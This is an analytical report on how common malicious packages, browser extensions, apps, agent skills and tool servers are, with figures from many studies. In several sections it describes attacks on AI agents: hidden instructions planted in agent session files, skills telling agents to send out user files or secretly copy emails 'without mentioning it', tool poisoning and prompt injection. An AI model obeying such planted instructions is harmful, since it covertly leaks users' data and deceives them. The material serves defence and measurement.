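Several of the largest incidents involved worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals publishing credentials from their machine and uses them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. It then does the same to the people who install those packages.

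Shai-Hulud, the first worm to spread itself on a large scale on npm, affected over 180 packages in September 2025. Semgrep's *Sha1-Hulud* (2025) describes a second wave in November that reached at least 525 packages. After several smaller attacks in April 2026, a group called TeamPCP used a variant against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites.

Earlier waves had begun with a stolen password or key. Unit 42 reconstructed how TeamPCP managed without one:

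1. On May 10, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's public code. An automatic check ran their code before anyone had approved the change.
2. That code put infected files into a storage area that the project's release process also used. The files stayed there for eight hours.
3. When a maintainer next updated the project, the release process loaded the infected files. They took a temporary publishing credential from the computer's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

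Within six minutes, npm had received 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. All had valid provenance, a signed record of the project and process that produced a package. The records were accurate because TanStack's real release process had been running at the time, but they could not show that someone had tampered with that process from the inside.

By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official JavaScript libraries of the AI company Mistral. The next day, someone published the worm's source code, so other attackers could use it. Another wave on May 19 produced 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour.

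Some of these campaigns also target AI agents. Twinkle describes TrapDoor, a set of 36 malicious packages found in May that added hidden instructions to the files coding agents read at the start of a session. An agent may receive these files as if the user had written them, so one malicious installation can keep giving it hostile instructions in later sessions.

### ChainDrop: 444 packages or 1,300?

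On August 4, 2026, attackers broke into the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a small library for storing data. They added a descendant of the Shai-Hulud worm, which researchers named ChainDrop, and released the project with valid provenance again. The worm then spread to packages from more than a dozen organizations.

Reports gave very different figures for how many npm packages the ChainDrop worm compromised. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. Integrity360 gave almost the same numbers, 452 packages and 2,251 versions, and Microsoft reported more than 400 packages. But TechRadar's headline was *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, about three times as many.

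The headline gave the number of versions as the number of packages. The article quotes the security company Aikido as finding at least 868 packages "across 1381 versions". The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) also correctly gives the figure as over 1,300 package versions.

The counts still disagree, because Aikido found twice as many packages as StepSecurity but far fewer versions. Timing explains part of this. StepSecurity warned that its count was still rising on the evening of August 4, and TechRadar published Aikido's the next day. The companies probably also differed in which versions they counted. SecurityWeek explains that the worm republished many old versions of the packages it infected. Aikido may have left out many of these, since it counted 1.6 versions per package and StepSecurity counted five. Together,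 the counts suggest that ChainDrop infected at least 444 packages, probably about twice that, and produced more than 2,200 malicious versions.

### Why two billion installs did not mean two billion infections

*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the most alarming number. The two billion is the sum of the normal monthly downloads of all the affected packages, and three of them account for about 87% of it. Elastic reports over 600 million monthly downloads for keyv and nearly 580 million for flat-cache, and Muncaster gives 557 million for file-entry-cache.

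These three are also often installed together. ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, uses file-entry-cache, which uses flat-cache, which uses keyv. Installing ESLint once can therefore add three downloads to the total.

The time before removal matters even more. The affected packages get two billion downloads a month, or about 2.8 million an hour. If ChainDrop's versions stayed online for 3.1 hours, the median for earlier takeovers, the packages would have been downloaded about 8.6 million times in that period, or 0.4% of the monthly figure. Counting only keyv, to avoid the overlap, gives 2.6 million.

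Even this figure overestimates infections, because many of those downloads were of older, clean versions. An npm project normally accepts updates only within the major version it already uses, so a project on keyv 5 would not have updated automatically to the malicious keyv 6.0.0. Some of these projects may still have been infected through the republished old versions. Automated systems also install the same packages repeatedly, so one infected company can account for thousands of downloads.

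There is much less direct evidence of infection. Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 separate environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories, under five accounts, that matched the way the worm stored stolen data. Both figures are minimums because Unit 42 can observe only some of the machines involved.

The monthly downloads of the affected packages are a poor guide to how many people an attack harms. Packages in the November 2025 wave had 132 million monthly downloads, about a fifteenth of ChainDrop's total, yet Semgrep reported 27,400 repositories of stolen secrets, sixty times as many as Unit 42 found for ChainDrop.

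### Package names that models invent

Attackers can also exploit AI coding models, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who guesses one of these names can publish a malicious package under it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November, Churilov checked the package names in their answers against the live registries, and counted a name as invented if it didn't exist when the model produced it. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. This is close to the 5.2% average that an earlier study found for commercial models in 2024, but far below the 21.7% it found for open models. The models had no tools, and an agent that looks packages up before installing them should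 do better.

An invented name usually causes only an error message, because there is nothing to install. It becomes dangerous when someone registers it, which has been rare so far. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were on a registry about six months later, and one of those had carried known malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the other 24. Researchers may have registered some of them to protect people.

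Churilov's list of the most widely shared names was accidentally public for those six months, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 names on the current version of the list was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, a rate of about 1% in both groups. The test was so small that it could rule out only a large effect.

The rate could rise quickly if attackers took more interest, because the models make the same mistakes. All five models invented the same 104 names, which account for 42% of invented mentions. An attacker who registered a few dozen of these names would reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries' naming rules already block some of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

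Checking that a package exists is not enough to prevent this. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and its detector flagged 179 of 823 package names. Half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI, and the other half existed but were flagged for suspicious registry details. The names that existed included skimage (the genuine package is scikit-image) and pil (the genuine package is Pillow). Suspicious details don't prove that a package is malicious, but an agent that requested one of these names would have received a stranger's package without an error.

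## How common is malware in browser extension stores and app stores?

Google labeled as malware about one in 180 of the extensions available in the Chrome Web Store between June 2022 and March 2025. Outside researchers calculated this rate from Google's labels. It is probably too low, because most removals from the store have no public explanation.

The best-known figures for app stores count rejected apps, so they measure attempts to get in. Apple has also published a more useful figure for 2025, when it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed its review and then changed to commit fraud.

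### Two censuses of the Chrome Web Store

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as blocking ads or checking grammar. With the right permissions, it can read the browsing history, alter network requests and rewrite the pages the browser displays. An agent working in a browser with a hostile extension may therefore read text that the extension has altered, even on a legitimate site.

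Of the 252,776 extensions that appeared in the Chrome Web Store between July 2020 and May 2023, Google removed 10,426 (4.1%) as malware, according to *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024). Such extensions steal data, spy on users or spread other malware. Google removed another 15,404 for breaking store policies. Google keeps no public archive of deleted extensions, so the study used ChromeStats, a service that has recorded the store's contents daily since July 2020.

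*Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) used the same service and label for extensions that were active at some point between June 2022 and March 2025. It found that 1,175 of 209,167 extensions, or 0.56%, were malicious.

This does not mean the store became seven times safer, because the earlier census includes a mass removal in the first days of October 2020. Google then deleted almost all of a group of 863 extensions with matching code, most of which replaced the browser's new-tab page with wallpaper. Thirty developers had more than 100 malicious extensions each and together account for at least 29% of the total, so a few developers can change the rate substantially.

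The labels are also unreliable. In the removal records that Chaudhry and colleagues examined, Google labeled 6,382 extensions as malware and 34,253 as "potentially unwanted software", meaning they did things they had not advertised. The two categories can be hard to tell apart. Another 154,848 removals, 72% of the total, had no label, and some of those were developers withdrawing their own work. If only 1% of the unlabeled removals were for malware, the malware count would rise by about a quarter.

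Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update, and the longest stayed for eight and a half years. Given that average, about 3,800 malicious extensions would have been in the store on an average day during their study, or roughly 3% of the total. If the malicious extensions in the later census lasted as long, between 320 and 440 would have been in the store on an average day. The store had 124,000 extensions in early 2023 and nearly 200,000 by the end of 2025, so between one in 280 and one in 620 would have been malicious.

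### What share of installs is malicious?

Google reported in *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) that less than 1% of installs from the Chrome Web Store in 2024 "were found to include malware".

The census suggests a much higher share for earlier years. The malicious extensions that Hsu and colleagues counted had 280 million users in total, or about 27,000 each. The harmless ones averaged 11,000 users each, or about 2.5 billion in total. Malicious extensions therefore had about 10% of all users in the collection. These totals count a person once for each extension they have, so they are closer to counts of installations than of people.

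The two figures may both be correct. Google published its figure in June 2024, so it covers less than half a year and would miss most malware that takes a year to find. An extension that turned hostile in 2025 was also clean when people installed it in 2024. Google does not explain how it treats such cases, or what it counts as malware.

| | Hsu and colleagues | Chaudhry and colleagues | Google |
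|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2020 to May 2023 | June 2022 to March 2025 | 2024, up to June |
| Who counted | Outsiders, from Google's labels | Outsiders, from Google's labels | The store's owner |
| Definition of harm | Removed as malware | Labeled as malware | "Malware", undefined |
| Share of listings | 4.1% | 0.56% | Not given |
| Share of installs | About 10% of users | Not given | Under 1% |
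| Time in the store | 380 days after last update | Not given for Chrome | Not given |

A more recent case shows how much the count depends on the definition of malware. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, October 2026) described 319 extensions with 13.4 million users that hijacked searches, recorded what people searched for and collected referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. The searches passed through servers that the operators controlled (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*).

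In a June 2026 talk, *On the Security and Privacy Risks of Browser Extensions*, Fass put the total at about 250,000 Chrome extensions with almost two billion active users. The 319 extensions are 0.13% of the listings but have about 0.7% of the users. This one campaign therefore comes close to Google's 1% if search hijacking counts as malware, but adds nothing if only theft of passwords or money counts.

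Neither popularity nor ratings would have helped an agent avoid the malicious extensions in the census. A quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users, while only about 15% of all extensions in the store had at least 1,000. Among extensions with ratings, the median rating was 5 stars for harmless ones and 4.997 for malicious ones.

A change of developer name is slightly more informative. Chaudhry and colleagues found that 20% of malicious extensions had changed developer names, compared with 11% of all extensions. Of the 23,033 extensions with such a change, 235 were labeled as malware, or about 1%, which is nearly double the overall rate.

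### How a harmless extension turns hostile

Browsers normally update extensions automatically, so whoever controls an extension's listing can change the code on its users' machines. Phone apps work the same way. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives a weekly average of 46.6 billion automatic app updates, about 16 for every download or repeat download, so most new code on these devices arrives without anyone deciding to install it.

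One way to gain control is to buy the extension. The Hacker News (2026) traced the history of QuickLens, a search tool with 7,000 users:

1. In October 2025, its developer offered it for sale, two days after publishing it.
2. On February 1, 2026, the store listing showed a new owner.
3. On February 17, the new owner released a malicious update. The search tool still worked, but the extension now removed security protections from every page and asked an outside server for new code every five minutes.

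The malicious code came from the server, not the extension's own files, and ran when the user opened a page, so a reviewer reading the files would have seen only a function that creates images. ShotBird, a second extension from the same developer, had a "Featured" badge from Google when it changed owners. It then showed users a fake Chrome update that installed malware on their computers.

The date an extension was sold doesn't always show when it turned malicious. According to a column on longform.social, "Save image as Type", a Featured extension with over a million users, changed owners in November 2025 and redirected sales commissions to its operator. But researchers had documented the group of extensions it belongs to in late 2024, so the trouble may have started before the sale.

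Attackers can also steal the developer's account, as they do with software packages. In August 2017, someone apparently did this to the developer of Web Developer, an extension with over a million users, according to Alta Densidad's *Hackean extensión de Chrome con más de 1 millón de usuarios*. The developer had to ask everyone to install a repaired version. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* cites a wave of 16 hacked Chrome extensions in December 2024.

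Some attackers attract users themselves with extensions that behave normally, then add malware years later. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes one such group, which the security company Koi exposed in December 2025. Five of its extensions, including a utility called Clean Master, had behaved normally since 2018. In mid-2024, an update made them download and run new code every hour, affecting 300,000 users. Five more extensions on Microsoft Edge, with over four million users, recorded every web address visited, every search and every mouse click. One of these, WeTab, had three million users.

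Koi blamed the stores for checking an extension when its developer submits it and trusting it afterward. Google contradicts this in its 2024 post, which describes periodic checks of how published extensions behave. Even if Google makes these checks, they can miss code that stays inactive until it receives a signal. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) describes a tool with 1.6 million downloads whose version 7.0.18 contained spyware that was switched off by default. Anyone watching the extension run would have seen its ads but no theft of browsing data.

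Removing an extension from a store may not protect people who already have it, and removed extensions can return. Google says it disables an extension in every browser when it finds a severe risk, but SC Media warned that people who already had ModHeader remained at risk until they deleted it. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that came back to the Chrome Web Store although Google had at some point recorded malware as the reason for removing them. Urban VPN Proxy and two related extensions, which had copied people's conversations with AI chatbots, were back by early 2026 after their developer submitted harmless versions.

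Some attackers now target people who use agents. The Hacker News describes an extension called "Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control" that claimed to let AI tools operate the browser but was a remote access trojan. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) assembled 341 malicious extensions, 187 of them from earlier public reports, and found that attackers were using interest in generative AI to spread them. We can't use this collection to estimate how common malicious extensions are, because it contains no benign ones.

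### Edge and Firefox

Microsoft and Mozilla run smaller extension stores than Chrome's. In December 2025, Edge had under 28,000 extensions and Firefox under 57,000. Neither store publishes its reasons for removing extensions, so researchers can't calculate a malware rate for either one as they can for Chrome.

Chaudhry and colleagues instead looked for Edge versions of extensions that Google had removed from Chrome as malware. They compared the code and checked the closest matches by hand, which confirmed 13 malicious extensions on Edge. Eleven were still available at the end of the study, with almost 134,000 users in total. On average, they had stayed on Edge for 551 days after Google removed the Chrome version. The count of 13 is a minimum for Edge, since the method could find only extensions that recognizably matched one from Chrome.

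Firefox has had malicious extensions too. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes GhostPoster, a campaign across all three stores that hid its code inside image files. Some of its extensions had been active since 2020. HotHardware's *DarkSpectre Malware Campaign Infected 8.8 Million Chrome, Edge & Firefox Users* reports that Koi has linked a single group to at least three campaigns, which had a combined 8.8 million users over seven years.

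### Why rejected apps are a poor measure of danger

Apple reviewed 9.1 million app submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.09 million, or 23%. Most of the rejected submissions were not attacks. The largest group, 1.35 million, broke the performance guidelines, which cover faults such as crashes and missing features. Only 151,159 broke the safety guidelines, which also cover offensive content. Apple later approved 387,087 of the rejected submissions.

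Google reports that it stopped 1.75 million apps from reaching Google Play in 2025. It calls these apps "policy-violating", which is a broader category than "malicious", the word news reports often use. The number was 2.28 million in 2023 and 2.36 million in 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google's explanation for the recent fall is that fewer people tried to publish bad apps, but it could also be that Google caught a smaller share of them.

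The number of bad apps a store rejects doesn't show how many get in. If one store received a million bad apps and rejected 99.9% of them, 1,000 would get in. If another received 10,000 and rejected half, 5,000 would get in. The first store would report about 200 times as many rejections as the second (999,000 against 5,000), but let in only a fifth as many bad apps.

Removals are a closer measure of what users encounter, because removed apps had been in the store. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a cleanup of outdated apps. The fraud removals equal about 4% of the 2.17 million apps in the store. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that nearly 59,000 apps changed after approval, such as a calculator or puzzle that became a tool for financial fraud. That is about one for every 37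 apps in the store. Apple doesn't say how long these apps were available or how many people downloaded them, so we can't calculate their share of installs.

Outsiders have reported far fewer cases. *Chrome Has a Malware Problem, and Google Needs to Fix It*, an older Tom's Guide article, put the known incidents of malicious apps in Apple's store at fewer than ten in a decade. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a fraudulent app need not contain malware and one incident can involve many apps. But the gap also suggests that publicly known incidents are a poor guide to how many bad apps get into the store.

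Google reports that its phone scanner, Play Protect, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. The figure was 13 million for 2024 and 5 million for 2023, according to heise online. These are counts of different apps, so they can rise when attackers produce many versions of the same malware.

Google also blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps from sources such as browsers and messaging apps. The protection covered 2.8 billion devices by the end of its expansion, or about ten devices for every blocked attempt. Google blocks these apps because they request sensitive permissions that criminals often abuse, so some may have been harmless.

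### How much does store review help?

The 1.75 million apps blocked from Google Play never reached users, so that count isn't comparable to the 27 million malicious apps found outside the store. A fair comparison would need the share of installs that were malicious in each place.

Even if Google Play had far less malware than other sources, app review would explain only part of the difference. Google also verifies developers' identities and bans those it catches, which makes repeated attempts harder and may push attackers to places without such checks. People who install apps from elsewhere may also be seeking riskier software, such as pirated apps. Google planned to make apps from unverified developers harder to install starting in fall 2026. If malware outside the store falls afterward, that would be some evidence that identity checks help even without app review.

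The Chrome Web Store shows the limits of review more clearly. Google checks each extension with machine-learning systems, and a person then looks at its images, description and policies. Reviewers examine the code more closely if something seems wrong. PyPI lets people publish without such a review, yet its estimated rate of malicious packages at any moment was lower, at between one in 4,500 and one in 19,000, compared with between one in 280 and one in 620 for Chrome extensions.

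This comparison is rough because both estimates leave out undiscovered malware, and Google's label covers new-tab hijackers, which have no real equivalent among Python packages. Chrome's rate would presumably be even higher without review. The speed of removal probably explains much of the gap, since PyPI deals with most reports within a day, whereas malicious extensions stayed in the Chrome store for an average of more than a year after their last update.

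Google could have found some of them sooner by comparing new extensions with those it had already removed. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that 86% of the extensions that broke the store's rules closely resembled ones Google had already vetted. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions with the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime.

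Stores could also share what they find with each other. In December 2025, Chaudhry and colleagues told Microsoft about seven malicious extensions that were still on Edge long after Google had removed their Chrome versions. Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day.

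## How common are malicious skills and tool servers made for agents?

In most counts since March 2026, between one in 1,000 and one in 300 skills in the large registries were malicious. But for a few weeks in February 2026, nearly 12% of skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent program, were malicious. A single campaign had uploaded almost all of these. The share of malicious tool servers is harder to estimate because the main studies count security weaknesses and unannounced changes, neither of which shows that a server's author means harm.

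### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md and often some scripts and reference documents. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a skill for reviewing code. The top of its SKILL.md file lists the skill's name, a one-line description, the requests that should trigger it, and permissions to read files and run shell commands. Three numbered steps then tell the agent to read the source files, run a bundled script on each one and write a report.

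An agent first sees only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task seems to match, it loads the full file and follows it. Many defenses against prompt injection look for commands in what should be data, such as a web page, where they stand out. But a skill consists of third-party instructions, as Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, so a malicious author only has to add a few harmful ones.

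*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who copied a legitimate skill for making presentations almost unchanged, but added three lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" script that sent the user's files to an outside server. Another skill instructed the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of the user's emails, without asking the user or mentioning it. Across all the malicious skills in the study, 84.2% of the harmful or dangerous elements were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in program code, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of them.

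A skill's scripts run on the user's machine with the user's privileges. According to the security company Snyk (2026), an OpenClaw skill inherits access to the command line, the user's files and saved credentials, the ability to send emails and chat messages, and memory that lasts between sessions. Users normally approve a skill once, based on its description, and it can then read files, download code and use the network without asking again. When Snyk wrote this in February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub.

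### The ClawHub campaign

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign.

The 335 skills were disguised as useful tools, including 111 for cryptocurrency and 57 for YouTube. Their documentation looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section listed another program as required, with instructions for getting it. On Windows, the program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent by the month to steal saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

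Installing a prerequisite is a normal step in setting up software, so an agent that follows a README would do it without question. The campaign therefore didn't need to override the user's request or confuse the model. The method was also easy to repeat. The 57 YouTube skills were variants of three tools, and most reused the same names with random letters added at the end.

Later collections still consist mainly of this kind of attack. Of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined from public ClawHub repositories, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. *MalSkillBench* concludes that the real-world samples reflect a few large campaigns.

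### Why the counts differ by a factor of 75

Several other groups have counted malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, examined ClawHub for Snyk at about the same time as Koi did. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkills*, scanned seven registries with the same method. The security company ESET reports the largest count in its *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers skills it scanned between March and May. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published ClawHub's own verdicts on its skills.

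| Count | Date in 2026 | Registries | Skills | Malicious | Share | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Suspicious behavior in a test, then two reviewers |
| Koi | Early February | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | A researcher checked each finding |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 3 | ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Manual review of some flagged skills |
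| Koi | February 16 | ClawHub | Over 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% | Not stated for the update |
| Wang and colleagues | March | Seven | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% | Manual review of all flagged skills |
| ESET | March to May | "Popular repositories" | Almost 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.33% | ESET's own classification |
| Koc and colleagues | May 31 | ClawHub | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | ClawHub's automated verdict |
| Etteib and colleagues | By June | LobeHub, skills.sh, ClawHub | About 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% | Manual review of flagged skills |

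Koi's first figure is about 75 times that of Liu and colleagues. Most of this gap comes from bulk uploads. Without the main campaign, Koi's count falls to 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. One actor was also responsible for 85 of the 157 skills in the January study, each of which impersonated a different brand. Without those 85, that study's rate falls to 0.07%. Without both sets of bulk uploads, the gap shrinks to about threefold. The copies were a danger to anyone choosing a skill from ClawHub that week, but the 12% mostly reflects how many skills one group uploaded.

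The rate of malicious skills also varies by registry. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 on ClawHub (0.61%), but only 7 among 30,789 on skills.sh (0.02%). An agent should therefore take the registry into account when estimating how likely a new skill is to be malicious.

The rate for a single registry can also differ widely between studies. For skills.rest, it is 0.60% based on Wang and colleagues' figures, but 0.08% based on Liu and colleagues' figures from two months earlier. Wang and colleagues covered fewer than half as many skills from that registry, and their reviewers confirmed attacks by examining the skills. Liu and colleagues applied a stricter test that also required some sign of suspicious behavior when they ran a skill.

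Their procedure shows how much the standard of proof matters:

1. Automated analysis flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills, or 4.4%.
2. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys. In 762 cases (0.8% of all skills), they saw at least one warning sign, such as a connection to an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers reviewed those 762 skills separately and agreed that 157 were malicious.

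Stopping after the first step would have produced a rate 27 times higher. Most of the skills reviewers cleared at the last step were legitimate tools for sensitive work, such as password managers and security testing programs.

The strict test also misses attacks. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the flagged but unconfirmed skills, 1.9% turned out to be attacks. If the same share of all the unconfirmed skills were attacks, that would add about 80 malicious skills and raise the overall rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained code that runs only after a trigger, which did not occur during the one-minute test. The study doesn't establish how much of that code was harmful, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

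Researchers also disagree about what "malicious" means. Etteib and colleagues counted 131 malicious skills, or 211 including tools for attacking other people's systems. ESET includes such tools. It also blocked a video skill that loads the user's access key for Google's Gemini, because the skill's author could later change the instructions to collect the key. The skill had apparently done nothing wrong yet, so it would probably have passed a test of its behavior.

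Some published percentages are miscalculated. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for the claim that the campaign's 800-odd skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. By Koi's own count of the registry, the share was 7.7%. The 20% figure probably comes from dividing a mid-February count of malicious skills (824) by an early-February count of all skills (3,984 in Snyk's data from February 3), which gives almost 21%.

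### Weak skills and malicious ones

The most alarming percentages come from studies that count weaknesses. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. The authors use the word for deliberate attacks, careless programming and patterns that could be dangerous even if nobody meant harm, and say their method can't reliably tell these apart. One such pattern is not specifying which version of another package to install, which is poor practice but very common.

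The same study reports that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". That wording is too strong, because the severity rating depends only on the type of pattern, so a legitimate password manager could be rated high-severity for handling passwords. A month later, Liu and colleagues searched the same two marketplaces and confirmed malice in 0.16% of skills, about a thirtieth as many. Even allowing for the attacks their test missed, 5.2% is a poor estimate of how many skills are meant to do harm.

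Snyk found security issues in 1,467 skills, but it counted fetching public web pages and having access to money as issues. Of these skills, 534 (13.4% of all skills) had an issue it classed as critical, and its reviewers confirmed that 76 skills were malicious. Its detector found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. Snyk's headline has caused more confusion by misreporting these results as "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills.

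Wang and colleagues have since repeated the headline claim in the research literature, writing that Snyk documented 1,467 malicious payloads. The Snyk team's later account, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, counts 76 and explains that the milder flags show exposure to attack, not malicious intent.

But the total for ClawHub is higher than 76, because the reviewers did not have time to check every flagged skill. Koi's count of 341 falls between Snyk's 76 confirmed cases and 534 critical ones, so the two audits are compatible.

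Snyk also found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. This is weak evidence that popular skills are safer, though they may well be. Snyk had tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on widely used skills, and a sample of 100 would usually contain no malicious skills if the rate were one in 300. Snyk warns that publishers can inflate download counts.

The scanners that marketplaces now use have the same problem. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's SkillSpector gave do-not-install warnings for up to 45.8% of ClawHub skills. If about 0.3% of skills are malicious, as ClawHub's verdicts suggested in May, fewer than one in 100 of these warnings are for malicious skills, even if the scanner catches every one.

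SkillSpector probably doesn't catch every malicious skill. In the data from Koc and colleagues, it flagged 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious (7%), but at least 28% of all the others. At these rates, a flag would make a skill about four times less likely to be malicious. Part of this gap may arise because the data count a missing scan as no flag. ClawHub's malicious verdicts also tend to coincide with detections by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus programs, whereas SkillSpector was built to estimate how much damage a skill could do with the access it requests, and a useful skill may need a lot of access.

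### How the registries responded

The registries removed malicious skills once researchers reported them. All 157 skills from the January study are gone, and only 8 of the 76 that Snyk found were still available when it published its findings. After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and with ClawScan, its own automated review. It blocks downloads of skills it judges malicious. In June it added SkillSpector.

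The share of ClawHub skills that are malicious has fallen since then. It was 11.9% by Koi's count in early February, 0.61% by Wang and colleagues' count in March, and 0.31% by ClawHub's own verdicts at the end of May. These counts used different methods, but even Snyk's February figure of 1.9%, which is much lower than Koi's, is about six times the May figure.

Much of the fall in the malicious share came from the registry's growth. If all 824 skills in Koi's second count had stayed on ClawHub until the end of May, they would have made up only 1.2% of the registry, which had grown more than sixfold. Removals and differences in method account for the rest of the fall. ESET found the same effect across several registries. Between March and May, the malicious share of the skills it had scanned fell from about 1% to 0.33%, while the number of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000.

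A rate of 0.3% is close to the estimate for Chrome extensions and well above the one for PyPI. But an agent can't install a skill that ClawHub has blocked, so the more relevant figure is the share of malicious skills that its scanners miss. That share is unknown but not zero. In March, Wang and colleagues found 262 previously unreported malicious skills on three registries that already had security checks.

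Unit 42 found five more malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May. Two of them used the February campaign's fake prerequisite almost unchanged, and one of those two had passed ClawHub's automated audit. Some attackers also design their files to get past automated scanners.

Another of the five skills worked without malware. It offered advice on banks and brokers. On each use, it fetched a list of products from the author's server and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the author a commission. The author could change the list without editing the skill. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

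### Tool servers that change after approval

A tool server gives an agent functions such as searching a database or booking a meeting. The agent's software puts the server's description of each tool into the model's context, and the model uses these descriptions to choose which tool to call. A malicious author can hide instructions in a description, which researchers call tool poisoning. An author can also run a harmless server until people rely on it and then make it malicious, which is called a rug pull.

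The best recent measurement is Kraishan's (2026) *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the public MCP registry in August 2026. Kraishan collected the records of all 21,643 servers and scanned the code of 14,353. The scanner reported at least one serious problem in 11.1% of those scanned, which Kraishan reduced to about 7.6% after checking a sample of the findings by hand. Most of these servers accepted network connections without checking who was connecting. Attackers can exploit this weakness, but it usually doesn't show whether the server's author meant harm.

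Estimates of tool poisoning are less reliable. The scanner looked for it, but the manual check covered only seven other kinds of problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites an early study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports an automated audit from July 2026 that found 47 cases among 414 servers, or 11%. Anyone could reach those servers over the internet, and they may not resemble the ones people normally install. Because the audit was automated, the experience with skills also suggests that confirmed attacks would be much rarer.

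Kraishan also found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or address between versions. In 40.6%, the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. A total of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and MCP does not notify people who have already installed a server when this happens.

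Honest developers also change hosting companies, so the 4.2% is not a rate of attacks. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding, but the finding was usually a weakness, and careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the weaknesses. A server's GitHub star count was a poor predictor of problems.

The 4.2% isn't an upper limit on rug pulls either. An owner can change what a server does without changing its address, and the change wouldn't appear in the registry, because none of its 72,606 version records includes the tool descriptions the model reads.

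## How likely is an agent to meet hostile content in its own work?

An agent that reads 100 random web pages has about a 0.08% chance of meeting a prompt injection, based on the rate of eight injected pages per million in Common Crawl. An agent that screens 100 job applications has about a 63% chance, based on a rate of about 1% of CVs. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites the CV rate from a study of CV screening.

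Both rates measure prevalence, the share of items in a population that contain an injection. Exposure, how often an agent meets such items in its own work, depends on the agent's task at least as much as on prevalence.

### One task and a thousand tasks

If a share p of all items is hostile, and an agent picks n items independently and at random, its chance of meeting at least one hostile item is

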